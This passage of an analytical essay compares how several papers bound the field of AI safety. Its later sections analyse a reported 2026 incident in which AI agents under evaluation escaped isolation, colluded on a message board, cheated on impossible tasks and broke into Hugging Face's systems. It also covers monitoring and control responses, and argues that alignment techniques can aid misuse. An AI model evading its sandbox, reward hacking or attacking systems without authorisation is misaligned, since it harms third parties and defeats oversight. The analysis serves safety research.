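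One worry is that work on catastrophes would lose out in such a broad field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it would not. This will not reassure people who fear human extinction, but the disagreement is then about the size of the risks, which a definition cannot settle.

The comparison of the three communities assumes that society neglects whatever AI safety leaves out, but other fields may be working on it. Research on bias, for example, has its own conferences and experts. If this division of labour works, a narrow AI safety field does little damage. Studies show that safety and ethics researchers seldom use each other's ideas, which suggests that the division works imperfectly. That supports closer cooperation more clearly than a merger.

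Harding and Kirk-Giannini want something close to a merger of AI ethics and AI safety. They recommend that companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, that research on social and catastrophic harms appear at the same conferences, and that safety funders support projects that don't mention catastrophe. They also cite the 2016 agenda as a sign that researchers already accept something like their definition. But the passage they quote concerns "unintended and harmful behavior", which doesn't include fraud, so researchers could accept it without agreeing with them about which harms the field covers.

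The definition is at least easy to state, and it does exclude some work. Research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, or on justice for people it has already harmed, falls outside the field unless it also aims to reduce harm. So does work on how AI could help people flourish. Part of the 2024 agenda's section on whose values a model should follow might fall outside even this broad definition.

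### How alignment could make misuse worse

Supporters of a wide scope usually say that alignment isn't enough to prevent misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung go further, and their argument that alignment techniques may make catastrophic misuse of AGI more likely runs roughly as follows:

1. To carry out a catastrophic plan with AGI, a person needs it to do what he wants.
2. Alignment techniques make systems do what people want.
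3. The same techniques work for good and bad aims.
4. Some people with access to the techniques or the systems will have bad aims, and the available safeguards won't reliably stop them.
5. So the better these techniques work, the more likely a catastrophic misuse becomes, other things being equal.

The premise about needing control is convincing for a long plan that an autonomous system has to carry out, but less so for a narrow tool. The researchers who inverted their drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules did not need a system that shared their goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also allow that a partly aligned system might be enough for a single catastrophic act.

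Training on feedback and representation engineering both illustrate how alignment provides control. InstructGPT was trained on feedback, and its developers had already noticed that it was easier to misuse. In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. Feedback training also teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model without any training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous to begin with. On this view, the refusals partly compensate for a danger that the same training created.

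The best-supported claim is that the techniques can serve any aim. A researcher who can make a model more honest by changing its internal activity can make it less honest in the same way. Bai and colleagues, who developed a method of training a model on feedback from another model, admitted that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

How someone can misuse a model depends on their access to it. Anyone with a chatbot account can try a jailbreak. A small amount of further training can undo a model's safety training, but this requires permission from the company or a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, so for now it is mainly a tool for designers and for people who have downloaded or stolen a model. Designers may themselves have bad aims, or a government may coerce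 them.

A sufficiently capable system might resist misuse on its own if its developers gave it that goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think developers might fail to do this, or not try, since few customers want an assistant that refuses their requests. Some safety researchers also want systems to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct their goals from outside. Someone who steals such a system can change its goals in the same way. Corrigibility therefore conflicts with resistance to misuse, and it is hard to see how to achieve both without controlling who can make corrections.

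A system aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally would leave out nobody whom it could harm, so the trade-off does not follow from the meaning of alignment. But whoever gains access to the system may be able to realign it with a smaller group. The trade-off also depends on whether the system keeps the goals people had when they trained it or follows their wishes as they change. Fixed goals are harder to exploit but can stop matching what people want, while a system that follows changing wishes is more useful to someone planning a series of crimes.

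Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment may increase misuse, but they call this conclusion speculative and don't estimate the size of the effect. They also say that alignment may be worth having even if it does increase misuse, so their argument isn't a reason to stop doing alignment research.

If it is right, researchers can't judge a technique by its effect on misalignment alone. A paper that did so for a better way to make models follow instructions would leave out the added risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want technical papers to include a short assessment of how irresponsible or malicious people could use the method. They want safety tests to consider misuse by a system's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by ordinary users. They also favour research on robustness, which makes a system's behaviour more stable without giving anyone finer control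 over it.

Their argument also complicates a claim in the DeepMind paper. Shah and colleagues suggest that techniques for aligning a model with any chosen target will help governance, because regulators could then demand behaviour that is hard to specify exactly. But a regime could use the same techniques to make models favour the ruling party.

Social measures seldom force a trade-off between misalignment and misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that slowing a race between companies, requiring outside risk assessments before release and clarifying who is liable for harm could each reduce both risks. They mention two exceptions. Public money for alignment research may fund more of the techniques that create the trade-off, and publishing a model's weights may reduce one risk while raising the other. This is a better argument for including governance than Ji and colleagues' claim that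 governance serves every objective of alignment, because it shows that governance can often reduce one risk without raising the other, which many alignment techniques can't do.

### Four boundaries

| Document | Includes | Leaves out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Mai | Training and design techniques against catastrophe | Safety tests, governance and the sociotechnical side | Focus |
| Shah and colleagues | Severe harm from misuse and misalignment | Mistakes, structural risks and smaller harms | What a developer can address, and how likely severe harm is |
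| Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung | Catastrophic misalignment and misuse, and the social conditions that affect them | Smaller harms, for the most part | Techniques that reduce one risk may increase the other |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | All research that aims to reduce harm from AI | Work on legitimacy, justice or flourishing with no such aim | Projects should compete on merit |

Leonard Dung co-wrote both the narrowest of these four documents and one of the broader ones in the same year. The question he was asking seems to have determined the scope, as with Everitt and Gabriel earlier. Three of the four include misuse. They disagree more about structural risk, which DeepMind leaves to others and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes under systemic risks. Four documents can't show what is typical of the field, but whether to study deliberate harm at all is no longer in dispute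 among them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 tests these categories. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the evaluation measured how well models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions.

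*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' records and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

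Many of these agents had tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce the expected answers by cheating. But they had read about the evaluation online, and their messages show that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each answer. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how the agents obtained their answers, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

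This is an accident in the 2016 sense, because OpenAI had a legitimate task in mind and the system it trained did something else that caused harm. OpenAI calls the cheating reward hacking and illustrates it with the well-known boat race example. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no malicious intent in its models' behaviour, and that a Hugging Face employee who worked on his company's account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

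The definition's requirement that the harm be unexpected fits less well. In late May, OpenAI staff had seen an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. Overlooking a warning is different from accepting the harm, as a company does when it knowingly sells a dangerous product.

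The incident took the form of a cyberattack. It resembled the 2016 agenda's example of abuse, which involved a "smart hacker", except that no criminal was in control. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part on 21 July in an announcement filed under "Security", which called the event a "security incident". In its account five weeks later, OpenAI discussed misalignment at length.

The DeepMind categories work better here because they separate misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway, so their behaviour counts as misalignment under these categories. Some agents declined. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, but it continued after another agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as permission.

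That exchange is hard to describe as a fault in one system. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Anwar and colleagues had raised the possibility of collusion between agents built on the same model. Critch and Krueger's concern with multiple systems is also relevant, although their worst cases involved systems with competing owners, whereas one company owned all these agents.

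Whether the incident also counts as structural depends on the definition. Under DeepMind's, it is not structural if one system's safety controls could have prevented it. OpenAI believes they could have. It already had software that monitored the reasoning its models write as they work, but had not applied it to these evaluations. It estimates that the version in use in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight, but even a somewhat later warning might have been enough to prevent the breach.

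In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's older sense, structure is a way of explaining harm, and there is a good deal to explain. The factors that OpenAI identifies fall under several headings:

| Contributing factor | Closest category | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheated and seldom gave up on impossible tasks | Accident (reward hacking) | Training that rewards a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
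| Agents adopted goals from one another | Accident, involving many systems | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| The test environment had unknown flaws | Security | Stronger isolation and continuous testing |
| Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning in these evaluations | Governance, as company practice | Compulsory monitoring of more capable models when they use tools in training and evaluations |
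| Early warnings did not lead to an adequate response | Governance, as company practice | Clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run |

A technical agenda like the one from 2016 would cover the first factor well and the second in part. The last two resemble a problem at Uber, where managers rarely checked on their operators. Raji and Dobbe thought the 2016 categories overlooked this problem. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule for staff may matter as much as better training of models.

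The evaluation's purpose also makes it hard to separate misuse from misalignment. Companies test hacking ability partly to learn how much a model could help an attacker, and DeepMind's plan against misuse relies on tests of dangerous capabilities. Testers often reduce safeguards to see what a model can do, but some of those safeguards also restrain a misaligned model. OpenAI later found that, during this evaluation, using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A test that helps guard against misuse thus gave misaligned agents an opportunity, the reverse of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's warning that work on alignment could increase misuse.

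The case for studying the two risks together, and for including company practice in safety research, is therefore stronger than it was in 2025. The incident neither supports nor weakens Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument that lost jobs and biased models belong in the same field.

The organisational side also depends mainly on OpenAI's own statements. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. Their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the company's planned remedies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have wanted to know whether commercial pressure affected the decision to run the evaluations without the usual monitoring, but neither account establishes this.

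OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and warns that people may deliberately use them for attacks. The same kind of break-in would then be misuse, carried out by an agent that followed its instructions.
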